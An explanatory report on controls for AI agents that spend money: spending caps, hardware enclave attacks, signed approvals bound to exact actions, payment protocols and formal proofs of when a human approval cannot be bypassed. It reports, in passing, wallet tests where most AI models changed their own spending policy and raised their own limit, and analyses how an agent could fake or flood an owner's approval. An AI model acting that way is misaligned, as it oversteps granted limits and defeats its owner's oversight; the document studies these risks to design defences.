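Wallets for AI agents usually rely on spending caps. The Paypers' *Coinbase launches Agentic Wallets for autonomous AI agents* reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase keeps the wallets' keys in enclaves and lets agents spend up to a cap per session and per transaction without approval of each payment. Cobo's *Policy Engine* describes a wallet service whose rules can allow a payment, refuse it or hold it for the owner. Turnkey's *Agentic Wallets* describes a rule that requires both the agent and a person to approve a sensitive action. Turnkey also allows a second agent to take the person's place, in which case no person has the final say.

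A cap over a period limits an agent's total spending, while a cap on each payment does not, because the agent can make many small payments. If the cap is *C* euros a day and a compromised agent goes unnoticed for *n* days, the loss is at most *C* × *n*. Longer-term caps lower that limit. The table gives the largest possible loss with caps of 500 euros a day, 1,500 a week and 4,000 a month, counting a month as 30 days.

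| Time before the owner notices | Daily cap only | Daily and weekly caps | All three caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | €500 | €500 | €500 |
| 7 days | €3,500 | €1,500 | €1,500 |
| 30 days | €15,000 | €7,000 | €4,000 |

These figures assume rolling windows, which count the spending in the previous 24 hours, 7 days or 30 days, as Cobo's do. A daily cap that resets at midnight would let an agent spend 1,000 euros within a few minutes, half before midnight and half after. Session caps limit the total only if the agent cannot keep opening new sessions. Caps on separate wallets add up, so ten agents with daily caps of 500 euros each can lose 5,000 euros in a day.

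A spending cap limits the size of a loss, but Acharya concedes that an agent can still act in undesirable ways within its limits. A list of permitted recipients helps, and Turnkey gives an example of a rule that lets one user send money to a single address. Neither kind of rule covers harm that doesn't involve a payment, such as deleting a file or sending a confidential email to a stranger. A compromised agent could also use up the day's allowance and delay payment of an urgent bill.

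### Why changing a cap needs stronger approval

An owner who mistakenly approves a 480 euro invoice loses 480 euros, but one who mistakenly raises the daily cap from 500 to 50,000 euros could lose up to 49,500 euros more each day until someone notices. Because a higher cap affects every later payment, changing it should need at least as much approval as the largest payment it would permit. The same applies to adding a recipient or replacing one of five approvers.

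The agent must not be able to change its own policy, as most models did in the wallet tests by Breckenridge and colleagues. The payments company Circle requires a second one-time code, sent by email, before a new policy takes effect on its agent wallets. This adds little protection if the agent can read the owner's inbox. The payments firm Ripple recommends that several approvers decide in sequence on policy changes in its custody service for companies. Ledger addresses the agent's access more directly by requiring a person to set the policy on a separate device. Lowering a spending cap can require fewer checks, since it reduces what a compromised agent can spend.

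### Laboratory attacks on enclaves

A spending cap enforced in an enclave works only while the enclave protects the key. Anyone with a copy of the key can sign payments without going through the policy engine and take the wallet's whole balance.

In 2025, researchers demonstrated three attacks that require physical access to the server:

- **WireTap** broke the attestation of Intel's SGX, an older enclave technology. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost of the equipment at less than $1,000. According to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, the researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. An attacker with such a key can vouch for code that is not in an enclave at all.
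- **Battering RAM** defeated memory protection on both Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says that the hardware cost less than 50 euros and that the attack needs only limited access to the motherboard. The Hacker News (2025) reported that an attacker could corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents, so the enclave could no longer rely on its own data. The attack affects servers with DDR4 memory.
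- **TEE.fail** reached newer servers with DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, report spending less than $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and signing keys from an AMD enclave. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads without protection. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, adds that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel.

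Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its enclaves aren't meant to protect against physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. This position fits the published designs, which rely on the company that houses the server not to tamper with it. But as Chuang and colleagues point out, many applications use enclaves so that customers don't have to trust that company. Some blockchain networks accept servers from anyone, anywhere, as long as they pass attestation.

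Chuang and colleagues expect physical attacks to remain possible because Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. Some services have responded by checking that a server is in a secure data centre, and some plan to accept only processors on an approved list. These measures make attacks harder, but they require some of the trust in the operator that enclaves were meant to remove.

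In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors without physical access. Milan was the first generation to support SEV-SNP. An attacker who already controls the server's software and firmware could use the secret to forge attestation reports for any firmware version, including the newest. This is more damaging to AMD's claims than the physical attacks, because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a hostile operator who uses only software.

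AMD published a security brief on the first stage of the attack. It told the researchers that the second stage needed no action because it depended on the first, which exploited a flaw AMD had already disclosed. Customers still have a problem because a forged report from an affected chip can show up-to-date firmware. They can avoid it by refusing reports from Milan processors. Shen and Qin also describe two other software attacks from 2026, Fabricked and StackWarp, which undermined SEV-SNP's protection of running machines. AMD has issued updates against both.

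These attacks could come from the wallet service's own staff, the company that houses its server, or an intruder who has taken over the machine. They would not help an agent that can only send requests to the service over the internet, because it controls neither the server's hardware nor its system software. An owner can limit losses by keeping little money in the agent's wallet, or by having someone other than the wallet service enforce a spending cap. Acharya proposes a program on a blockchain that holds the owner's funds, lets the agent spend, for example, up to 10 units of the digital dollar USDC a day, and requires the owner's approval for more. The blockchain network applies the cap, so it would still limit a thief who had the agent's key. Acharya's security analysis is qualitative and includes no tests of a working system.

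## Signatures that cover the exact action

A spending cap permits any payment below a limit, but the owner's approval of the Alder Print invoice should permit only that payment. A digital signature over the payment order can restrict the approval in this way. However, the signature doesn't guarantee that the payment shown on the owner's screen matches the bytes the device signs.

### What you see is what you sign

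Cryptographers faced this difficulty when businesses began to replace handwritten signatures with digital ones. The requirement that a signature cover the same content the signer was shown is usually called "what you see is what you sign", a name Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen gave it in 1998. A handwritten signature stays on the page with the words the signer read, but a digital signature covers a file that a program has to turn into words. Another program, or the same one with different settings, may show different words while the signature remains valid.

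*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) points out that hardware wallets and some banking devices meet the requirement with a trusted display.

Banks also had a cheaper method, described in *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010). The bank texts the customer the amount, the account number and a code, and the customer types the code into the computer to confirm the payment. The bank writes the message from the order it received, so if malware has changed the account number, the message contains the changed number. The method works even on an infected computer, provided the customer compares the digits. The paper proposed having the phone do the comparison instead, by photographing the payment on the computer's screen and checking it against the bank's message. The phone read the screen correctly in 49 of 60 attempts.

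That comparison would help less with an agent. If the agent copied a false account number from a forged invoice, the screen and the bank's message would both show the same false number.

### The European rule on amount and payee

European payment law has a similar requirement, called dynamic linking, for remote electronic payments that need strong customer authentication, a check based on at least two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Article 5, in *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, requires the payment provider to tell the payer the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate it. The provider must also protect the information displayed to the payer throughout the process, so the rule is close to "what you see is what you sign".

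The law does not prescribe a technology, but its recitals mention one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible bases for the code (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018). A banking app could, for example, compute a six-digit code from a secret key, the amount and the account number. A code computed for a payment of 480 euros to Alder Print would then fail if the amount were changed to 4,800 euros.

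For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and to the payees. If the owner approves a batch of 480 euros for Alder Print and 60 euros for a paper supplier, the code must cover the 540 euros and both names. The wording of Article 5 does not require it to cover how the total is divided between them.

The EU is replacing the law around this rule. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council adopted its position on the replacement on 29 October by 27 votes to none. As of 2 November, the European Parliament still had to vote on that text.

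The amount and payee are enough for a simple transfer, but an agent may also send emails or delete files, actions that involve neither. Kodathala and colleagues therefore extend dynamic linking to the complete effect of an action, meaning every detail that determines what happens.

### What a passkey signs

Many people already have a passkey that could make such an approval. Passkeys follow WebAuthn, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. As with a security key, the website sends a challenge, usually a random number, for the device to sign. The browser puts the challenge in a record called the client data, together with the site's address. The authenticator, the part of the device that holds the passkey, then signs a message with two parts:

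s = Sign(*k*, *a* ‖ H(client data)).

Here *k* is the private key, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and *a* is the authenticator's data, which includes the service the passkey belongs to and whether the user unlocked the device. The signature covers the site's address, so a signature the user makes on a look-alike site fails on the real site.

A random challenge means nothing to a person, so displaying it would serve no purpose. For an approval, the service can replace the challenge with a hash computed from the payment order, so that the passkey's signature also covers the order. The authenticator still cannot show the order, because it receives only the hash, and the amount and payee cannot be recovered from that. As with a security key that has no screen, the owner has to rely on the web page to show what the signature will approve.

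### The invoice in the ASU gateway

ASU, short for Agent Step-Up, is the approval system that Kodathala and colleagues built as a reference design. It has a gateway on a separate machine, which holds the credentials for payments, email and files. The agent has only a session token that lets it send requests to the gateway. The Alder Print payment goes through the following steps:

1. The agent sends a tool call to pay the invoice and may add an explanation in its own words. The gateway converts the call into an effect descriptor, a standard description of the action. The descriptor includes the tool, the type of effect ("pay"), the account, the amount and currency, the reference, the identities of the owner and agent, and an expiry time. It leaves out the agent's explanation.
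2. The gateway writes the descriptor in a canonical form and computes its SHA-256 digest, another word for a hash. Canonical form gives equivalent descriptions the same text. For example, `{"currency":"EUR","amount":480.0}` and `{"amount":480,"currency":"EUR"}` both become the second version, because the standard fixes the order of the fields and the way to write numbers.
3. The gateway's policy requires approval for this amount. The gateway stores the descriptor and gives the agent only an identifier for the pending request.
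4. The owner opens the approval page on a phone. The gateway sends the page directly to the phone and draws a card from the stored descriptor, with every payee in the title. The agent's explanation is in a closed box labelled as untrusted.
5. The owner approves with a fingerprint or another unlocking method, and the passkey signs a challenge that includes the digest. The gateway checks the signature and keeps it as a receipt.
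6. The agent sends the identifier again. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored descriptor.

Write Δ for the descriptor and C for the conversion to canonical form. The digest and the challenge are

*h* = H(C(Δ)) and *c* = H(C(*tag*, *h*, *id*, *n*, *g*)).

The *tag* is a fixed label that marks the message as an ASU approval, *id* identifies the request, and *n* is a random number. If the owner also agrees to similar actions in future, *g* is the digest of that permission; otherwise it is empty. Each value has its own named field instead of being run together with the others, so two different sets of values cannot produce the same text.

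Each tool has a closed list of permitted inputs, and the gateway refuses any call that contains an input not on the list. A payment can have only one amount and one currency. These restrictions matter because people could dispute what the owner approved if the signed description were ambiguous.

Kodathala and colleagues don't claim to be the first to tie an approval to the digest of an action. Microsoft's agent toolkit and a research protocol called SUDP also do this.

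### What happens when the amount or payee changes

The result depends on when the change occurs.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent asks for 4,800 euros from the start | The card shows 4,800 euros, and the owner can refuse |
| After the approval, the agent sends the call again with a different amount or account | The digests differ, so the gateway reports a mismatch and pays nothing |
| The agent presents the same approval a second time | The gateway has marked it as used and does not pay again |
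| Someone alters the amount in the owner's records | The altered order no longer matches the signed digest |

In the second case, the gateway would execute its own stored copy even without the comparison, but the comparison reveals the attempt. None of these checks helps if the invoice was forged before the agent read it. The card would then accurately show the forger's account, and the owner would have to recognise that it was not Alder Print's.

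In ASU's usual mode, the gateway checks the owner's signature and then pays with credentials it already holds, so the bank has to trust the gateway instead of checking the signature itself. Another mode requires less trust because the gateway issues a short-lived signed token that contains the digest, and the receiving service checks the token before it acts.

### Seven properties of an approval

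Kodathala and colleagues divide their test for an approval into seven properties.

| Property | Requirement | How ASU addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | The agent cannot read, forge, answer, cover up or reuse an approval | The owner approves on a phone |
| Effect binding | Only the action whose digest the owner signed can run | The challenge includes the digest |
| Freshness and single use | An approval expires and permits one execution at most | The gateway marks it as used |
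| Trusted rendering | Trusted code draws the request, and different actions give different cards | The gateway draws the card from the descriptor |
| Non-repudiation | Anyone with the public key can check what the owner's device signed | The gateway keeps the signature as a receipt |
| Scope integrity | Permission for repeated actions covers only what the owner agreed to | The signature covers the limits |
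| Flood resistance | The agent cannot obtain approval by sending many requests | The gateway limits requests and blocks the agent after three refusals |

The proofs for ASU cover the central properties under stated assumptions. One assumption is that the gateway's page shows the owner the card that belongs to the challenge, which is necessary because a passkey authenticator does not display the challenge itself. A receipt therefore proves that the owner's passkey signed the order for 480 euros, but it proves that the owner saw that order only if the page showed it correctly.

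### Limited grants for repeated actions

If a courier sends three bills in one afternoon, for 40, 45 and 38 euros, the owner can tick "allow similar" when approving the first. The gateway, not the agent, then creates a grant from the approved descriptor, and the passkey signs the grant's digest along with the approval.

A grant can leave open only the amount, up to a cap, and free text, up to a certain length. Any account, email recipient, file location or web address must stay the same. The grant also has an expiry time and limits on the number of uses and the total amount. With a cap of 50 euros per payment and a total of 150, the agent could pay the other two courier bills without asking again. A 60-euro bill, or a 45-euro bill payable to another account, would need a new approval.

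ASU's grants are too narrow for a monthly bill because each applies to one tool in one session. Its default policy also requires a fresh approval, which no grant can replace, once the owner's agents have carried out five actions or spent 200 dollars within ten minutes. A 480 euro invoice exceeds the spending limit by itself. The owner could relax the default, but a grant makes careless approval more harmful because a single tap then covers several payments.

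### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

In ASU one gateway checks everything, but an online purchase involves several companies that may not trust one another. Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, so that each company can check the customer's approval. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles. A shopping agent finds the goods, a merchant sells them, and the merchant's payment processor handles the payment. A credential provider supplies the means of payment, such as a card number restricted to one purchase. The customer gives consent on a trusted surface, which must not use a language model.

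The customer's consent consists of two signed documents called mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods. The payment mandate shows the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor that the agent may pay for it.

Suppose the owner is present while an agent orders 480 euros' worth of leaflets from Alder Print's online shop:

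1. The shop signs a checkout with the goods and the price, and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent prepares both mandates, which contain a hash of the checkout, and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The owner sees the final checkout and signs the mandates.
4. The credential provider verifies the payment mandate and releases a payment credential. The card network also verifies the mandate if it is involved.
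5. The shop compares the hash in the checkout mandate with the checkout it created. The payment processor confirms that the credential is for this purchase.

If the agent has altered the basket or the price, the hashes differ and the shop must refuse the order. The companies also issue receipts, which AP2 links to the mandates so the parties can use them as evidence in a dispute. The specification leaves the dispute procedure to others.

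If the owner will be absent for the purchase, they sign "open" mandates in advance. These state limits, such as leaflets from Alder Print for no more than 500 euros, and name the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the final mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The companies check both signatures and compare the purchase with the limits. The owner has approved a set of possible purchases and never sees the one the agent chooses.

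The owner's approval can be more or less independent of the agent, depending on how companies deploy AP2. The specification lets a verifier accept a mandate based on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own credential. It also lets one company perform all five roles. If the same company runs the agent and the trusted surface and vouches for the user's consent, the merchant has little evidence of that consent beyond the company's assurance.

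Repeated purchases are another weak point. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless a verifier rejected the previous attempt, but because AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker, someone else has to track whether the mandate has been used. Kodathala and colleagues found the same dependence in AP2's reference code, where a budget applies across purchases only if the company integrating the code records earlier spending.

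### Where the payment standards stand

According to its original roadmap, AP2 began with card payments made while the customer is present. Google has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys. The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that Google released version 0.2 at the same time, adding purchases made while the customer is absent.

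The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced its work on agents on 28 April, with AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as the first contributions to its payments work. Verifiable Intent uses a chain of signed limits to record what a customer authorised. Mastercard developed it with Google, and it is compatible with AP2. *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the two as a foundation that the alliance's payments group will evaluate and develop further, so neither is yet a FIDO standard.

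The card networks are also working through EMVCo, the technical body that American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa own. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* reports that the draft framework EMVCo released on 1 September 2026 creates no new requirements for subscription merchants. EMVCo accepted public comments until 30 September.

The draft's main proposal is Intent Services, a shared record of what the customer authorised. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that may spend 300 dollars a month on groceries. Each purchase may look acceptable to the shop that receives it, even though the fourth takes the total over the limit. The shared record would let the companies involved check the running total, which a signature on a single purchase doesn't show.

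It is still unclear how these efforts will fit together. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair FIDO's payments group, and both companies also part-own EMVCo, so they are helping to shape two sets of specifications. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports a further effort to connect the protocols. FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry still had to establish open standards for verifiable human authorisation.

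### Readable signing on blockchains

Cryptocurrency wallets have always signed exact data, but their owners often could not read it. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) describes how signing methods have developed on Ethereum, the largest blockchain for applications. The earliest, `eth_sign`, accepted any string of bytes and did not indicate which application it was for. Developers have since deprecated it as unsafe. Its successor, `personal_sign`, adds a fixed prefix that marks the data as an Ethereum message, but the message itself is still unstructured.

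EIP-712, a standard proposed in 2017, gives the message named fields with defined types, such as a recipient and an amount. The wallet signs

H(1901 ‖ *domain* ‖ *message*),

where H is Ethereum's hash function, 1901 stands for two fixed bytes, and *domain* and *message* are themselves hashes. The domain typically covers the application's name and version, the blockchain and the address of the program that will check the signature. A signature for one application is therefore invalid in another.

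A message with named fields can still be hard to understand. If Alder Print accepts the digital dollar USDC, a payment of 480 appears in the data as 480000000, because USDC amounts are recorded in millionths. The recipient appears as 40 hexadecimal digits, and the function may have a name that only a programmer would recognise. Qin and Duan note that wallets often overwhelm users by displaying these raw fields.

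ERC-7730, which engineers at Ledger proposed in 2024, lets an application's developer publish a file that specifies how wallets should display each field of a request. The file can specify that 480000000 is a token amount and should appear as "480 USDC", or that a number represents a date. It also identifies the program it describes, so a wallet can check whether the file applies to the request.

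EIP-712 defines what the signature covers, and ERC-7730 helps the wallet explain it. The owner's signature covers the payment data but not the ERC-7730 file that describes it. If the file labels a field wrongly, the owner can rely on a false description and still produce a valid signature. Wallets therefore need a reliable way to decide whose files to accept.

### Commands that a program must decode first

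A payment order has a few fields with fixed meanings, but a computer command may not. Suppose the agent asks to run `bash tidy-invoices.sh`. Even if a card shows that exact command and the gateway executes exactly what the owner signed, the owner won't know whether it sorts the invoices or deletes them, because that depends on what is in the script. ASU flags commands that contain program code and always asks for approval when a tool has no defined list of inputs, but it does not determine what the code would do.

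Weng defines the property that an approval for such a command should have, and calls it consent integrity. A trusted program, the mediator, stands between the agent and the computer. For every consequential action *A*, it must meet four conditions:

1. The mediator computes the description that the person sees, R(*A*), from the action itself and not from the agent's account of it.
2. R(*A*) includes the facts that matter for security. Examples are whether the action sends data over the network, runs downloaded code, reads passwords or keys, destroys data permanently, or changes files outside the agent's workspace.
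3. The description and the person's answer travel over a trusted path.
4. No other action can run under the consent that the person gave to R(*A*).

The second condition is much harder to meet for commands than for payments. A wallet's transaction is readable after a little decoding. On a computer, the mediator detects low-level events, such as a program starting or a file changing, and has to infer their significance while the agent may be trying to mislead it. Weng accepts that no decoder can classify every action correctly. For example, it may be unclear what a compiled program will do.

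Weng therefore proposes a weaker version, defined relative to a particular analyser. The mediator must show every security-relevant fact that the analyser can reliably extract. If the analyser cannot classify something, the mediator must label it "uninspectable" or high-risk. This is meant to eliminate silent approval bypasses, in which a security-relevant action runs without the mediator showing either the relevant fact or a warning.

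Weng's prototype removes irrelevant text from a command, undoes layers of encoding, and reads any local script that the command would run. If `tidy-invoices.sh` only sorts files in the workspace, the command can proceed without a prompt. If the script deletes files, the prompt mentions the deletion. If it starts an unknown compiled program, the prompt says that the action can't be inspected. The prototype also records where files came from, so a script that the agent downloaded earlier counts as code from the internet. Weng assumes that the trusted path and the barrier that forces all of the agent's actions through the mediator already exist, and does not implement them.

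An "uninspectable" label accurately reports the analyser's limits, but it returns the decision to a person who probably has less information about the command than the analyser. To reduce prompts, the prototype lets a list of trusted tools run without one. Harmful uses of those tools can pass unnoticed, but a shorter list means more interruptions. In Weng's tests, the prototype allowed some harmful commands without a prompt and still marked most ordinary ones as uninspectable.

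Developers can avoid part of the problem by giving the agent narrow tools instead of a command line. For example, a card can fully describe the effects of a tool that only moves invoices and takes a source and a destination as its inputs. But the agent then can't handle tasks for which nobody has built a tool.

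## What formal proofs say an approval needs

Testers can only test a gate against attacks they think of, and an agent might find another. A formal proof rules out every attack that an attacker with a stated set of powers could make. Researchers have used such proofs to work out which connections an approval device needs and to check ASU, the gateway that ties a passkey's signature to an exact action.

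### How a protocol proof works

A protocol is a set of rules for who sends which message, and when. To prove something about a protocol, researchers first list the parties, such as the owner, the agent's computer and the bank. They then state which parties have a direct channel between them and what an attacker can do on each channel. Many proofs use a model that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published in 1983. In this model, an attacker can read, block, alter and invent messages on any open channel, but cannot forge a signature or guess a secret key.

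Finally, the researchers state a property that must hold in every run, meaning every possible sequence of steps, including steps the attacker adds. For the Alder Print invoice, the property could be that the bank pays an order only if the owner approved it earlier. Any run that breaks the property is an attack.

The attacker can open any number of sessions and mix their messages, so nobody can check every run one by one. Researchers often use the program Tamarin to analyze all runs at once. According to *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025), Tamarin constructs either a proof that covers any number of participants or a counterexample that shows an attack. Researchers have applied it to the TLS 1.3 protocol for secure web connections, to 5G and to the EMV standard for card payments.

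A Tamarin user describes a protocol as a set of rules. *AutoTam* (2026) gives their general form as [*l*] –[*a*]→ [*r*], where *l* lists the facts that must hold before a step, *r* lists the facts that hold after it, and *a* is the event that Tamarin records. A simple rule for payments might be

[Approved(*id*, *m*)] –[Pay(*id*, *m*)]→ [Paid(*id*)].

The step uses up the fact Approved(*id*, *m*), so one approval cannot lead to two payments. The user writes the property as a lemma, Tamarin's term for a logical formula about the recorded events. Here, the lemma would require an event in which the owner approves *m* to come before any event Pay(*id*, *m*).

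A gate that never paid anything would satisfy this lemma, so researchers also need to show that an honest approval can succeed.

### A person, a compromised computer and a trusted device

The same problem arose before AI agents in online banking and internet voting, where malware may control the user's computer. *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) determines when a person can still communicate securely with a remote server. It assumes that people can read, compare and copy messages and make up random values, but cannot encrypt or sign anything without help. The person may also have a trusted device, such as a card reader or even a sheet of paper with codes.

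Basin and colleagues drew each arrangement as a graph, with an arrow wherever one party can send messages to another. If the person starts with no secrets, no protocol works without a direct link between the person and the device. With such a link, two arrangements allow the person to send a secure message, at least from a list agreed in advance:

- The person can enter something into the device, and there is a path from the device to the server.
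- The device can show something to the person, and there is a path from the person to the server.

Either path may run through the compromised computer.

To send a message of their own choosing without the computer learning it, the person has to enter it into the device. Protecting the message only against changes is easier, and a device with a small screen and no buttons can be enough. Suppose that such a device shares a secret key *q* with the bank. The owner types a payment order *m* into the computer, which passes it to the device. The device shows *m* along with a check code,

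*c* = H(*q* ‖ *m*).

The owner checks the order on the device's screen and copies the code into the computer, which sends *m* and *c* to the bank. The bank recomputes the code and compares the two. If the computer gave the device a different order, the owner would see it on the screen. If the computer changed the order afterwards, the code would no longer match. Basin and colleagues verified this protocol in Tamarin.

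The computer can read the order throughout. For approvals this often does not matter, because the agent prepared the order in the first place.

### The inalienable human-in-the-loop

Breckenridge and colleagues adapted this approach to AI agents. They require an "inalienable" human-in-the-loop, meaning a person whom the agent cannot remove from the decision. The parties are the owner, the computer that the agent controls, and the service that carries out the action. A protocol has two stages. Enrolment gives the service a verification key *K*, and approval gives it a proof π that the owner approved a message *m*. A public check, Verify(*K*, *m*, π), returns 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if not.

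The protocol must have two properties:

- **Completeness.** If everyone follows the protocol and the owner agrees to *m*, the service obtains a valid proof for *m*.
- **Approval-binding.** Whatever the agent does, it can produce a valid proof for *m* only if the owner saw a request for *m* and agreed to it.

Each property is easy to achieve alone. A service that rejects everything is approval-binding, and one that accepts everything is complete.

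Each channel has one of four labels, which determine what the attacker can do.

| Channel | Can the attacker read messages? | Can the attacker insert its own messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure (ins) | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic (auth) | Yes | No |
| Confidential (conf) | No | Yes |
| Secure (sec) | No | No |

The attacker can block or delay messages on all four.

Basin and colleagues treated every channel that avoids the compromised computer as secure, and allowed the device and the server to share keys from the start. Breckenridge and colleagues label the channels to and from the device separately and assume no shared keys, so their model is detailed enough to distinguish a hardware wallet from a security key.

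### Why the agent's computer is not enough

Theorem 4 in the paper states that if every message between the owner and the service passes through the agent's computer, no protocol can be both complete and approval-binding. The proof imagines an agent that simulates the owner:

1. Suppose that a complete protocol exists. The owner starts with no secrets, so the owner's messages depend only on the protocol's instructions, the messages received and the decision to approve or refuse.
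2. The agent runs a simulated owner on its computer. It gives the simulation every message meant for the real owner and sets the decision to "approve".
3. The service receives the same messages as in an honest run. Because the protocol is complete, the service must accept, so Verify(*K*, *m*, π) = 1.
4. The real owner never saw a request. The protocol is therefore not approval-binding.

Better cryptography cannot help, because the service has no information to distinguish the two runs. The theorem holds even for an owner who could compute signatures mentally.

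Real owners do know secrets, such as passwords, but an ordinary password stops helping once the owner types it into the computer, because the agent can then reuse it. Basin and colleagues proved that secrets shared with the server can be enough, but each works only once. They add that people would normally read such secrets from a code sheet, which their model counts as a trusted device.

Theorem 4 applies to a "yes" in the agent's chat window, a permission prompt on the agent's own machine, and a code sent to an inbox the agent can open, as in the wallet tests where most models raised their own limit.

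The theorem assumes that the agent already controls the computer, so it does not imply that every such gate will fail in practice. Breckenridge and colleagues accept that software restrictions often prevent such control. If those restrictions fail, however, the approval prompt offers no separate protection.

### The two conditions for a secure approval

Adding a trusted device makes a secure protocol possible, but only if the device has suitable channels to both the owner and the service. Write O for the owner, D for the device, S for the service, and ℓ(X→Y) for the label of the channel from X to Y. According to Theorem 7, a complete and approval-binding protocol exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

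1. ℓ(D→O) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(O→D) ∈ {auth, sec}.
2. ℓ(S→D) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(D→S) ∈ {auth, sec}.

The first condition is that the device can show the owner something the agent cannot read, or the owner can send the device something the agent cannot forge. Otherwise, the agent can impersonate the owner to the device. The second condition is the same, but between the service and the device. Otherwise, the agent can impersonate the device to the service, which then enrols the agent's key. Both impersonations work like the simulation in Theorem 4.

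To prove that the conditions are also sufficient, Breckenridge and colleagues give protocols for every case. One of them uses an authentic channel from the owner to the device and another from the device to the service. For the Alder Print payment it works as follows:

1. At enrolment, the device creates a private key *k* and a public key *K*. It sends *K* to the service over the authentic channel.
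2. The service later sends the order *m*, for 480 euros, to the agent's computer, which displays it.
3. If the owner agrees, the owner enters *m* on the device.
4. The device signs *m* with *k* and returns the signature through the computer.
5. The service checks the signature against *K* and *m*.

The agent could display 480 euros while the service is waiting for approval of 4,800. The owner would then enter 480, and the signature would not be valid for the larger order.

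In the security proof, the channel at enrolment is authentic, so the service can only have stored the device's own key. The channel from the owner is also authentic, so the device signs only messages that the owner entered. A valid signature on an order the owner did not approve would have to be a forgery, which is impossible in the model.

Retyping an account number for every payment would be tedious. A device with a trusted display can show the order and accept a button press instead, which gives the same guarantee.

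### Which devices pass

A device's display and input determine whether it meets the first condition. A display is trusted if the agent can neither imitate it nor show a false request on it, and private if the agent cannot read it. An input is trusted if software cannot operate it. A button or fingerprint sensor can only confirm a request, while a keypad lets the owner enter the message itself.

| Display | Input that software can operate | Trusted button or sensor | Trusted keypad |
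|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trusted nor private | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Private but not trusted | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Trusted but not private | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Trusted and private | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A device with a private display meets the requirement even when the owner types the answer on the agent's own computer. The device can show a new random code beside each request and sign only after it receives that code. The agent cannot read the code, so it has to wait until the owner decides to type it in, and the code is valid only for the request the owner saw.

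Whether the device meets the second condition depends on its signing key. The service needs evidence that the key is in the device and that the agent has no copy. Attestation can show that the device created the key. It also shows that nobody else has the key, unless the owner can extract it, in which case the service has to trust the owner not to share it.

Breckenridge and colleagues combine these tests to classify devices and approval methods. A "strong" result holds even if the owner tries to hand the approvals to the agent, while a "weak" result holds only if the owner is honest.

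| Device or method | First condition | Second condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman | Met | Met | Strong |
| Ledger Nano X, Flex or Stax, key that the owner cannot extract | Met | Met | Strong |
| Ledger Nano X, key from a recovery phrase | Met | Met if the owner is honest | Weak |
| Countersign | Met | Met | Strong |
| Security key without a screen | Not met | Met | Neither |
| World app | Not met | Met with optional evidence | Neither |
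| Push-approval app, such as Duo Mobile | Met | Not met | Neither |
| Codes from an authenticator app | Not met | Not met | Neither |
| Codes by text message or email | Not met | Not met | Neither |

The Nano X appears twice because its result depends on how the app on it manages keys. The screen, buttons and secure element are identical in both cases, but the strong result needs a purpose-built app.

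World issues credentials showing that the holder is a unique human, but these do not show that the person approved a particular action. By default, the owner confirms a request by tapping the screen in the World app, and software can generate taps. Under a draft specification, the phone's hardware would sign a record of whether a biometric check took place. With that record and proof that the app is genuine, World could provide strong evidence of approval for actions that a service registers in advance.

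The classification counts only what the service can verify for itself, so a "neither" result does not mean that someone has broken the product. Duo, for example, reports to the service that the user approved a request but provides no evidence about the user's key. Breckenridge and colleagues could not inspect the app's closed code, so they assumed it met the first condition. A service that trusted Duo to check keys and report approvals honestly could achieve a strong result on Android.

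Countersign's strong result holds only while the phone's operating system is intact.

### Owners who want the agent to decide

A weak result is not enough for an employer that requires staff to approve every payment above 100 euros, because an employee who can extract the key could give it to the agent and later blame the agent for a bad payment. With a strong protocol, the signature is evidence that a person took the physical step of approving.

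Breckenridge and colleagues still model the person at the device as honest. They reason that if someone presses the button, even unwillingly or carelessly, a human was in the loop. They model a person's wish to delegate as a weaker channel, because the service can no longer assume that the key has stayed in the device.

The model also assumes that agents cannot press buttons. A determined owner could build a machine to do it, but Breckenridge and colleagues consider that a significant barrier. They add that such an owner could hardly claim ignorance. The owner could also lend the device to a colleague, and only a biometric check at every approval would prevent that. The model does not cover lending, because it assumes that the service has already established who owns each enrolled device.

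### The machine-checked proofs for ASU

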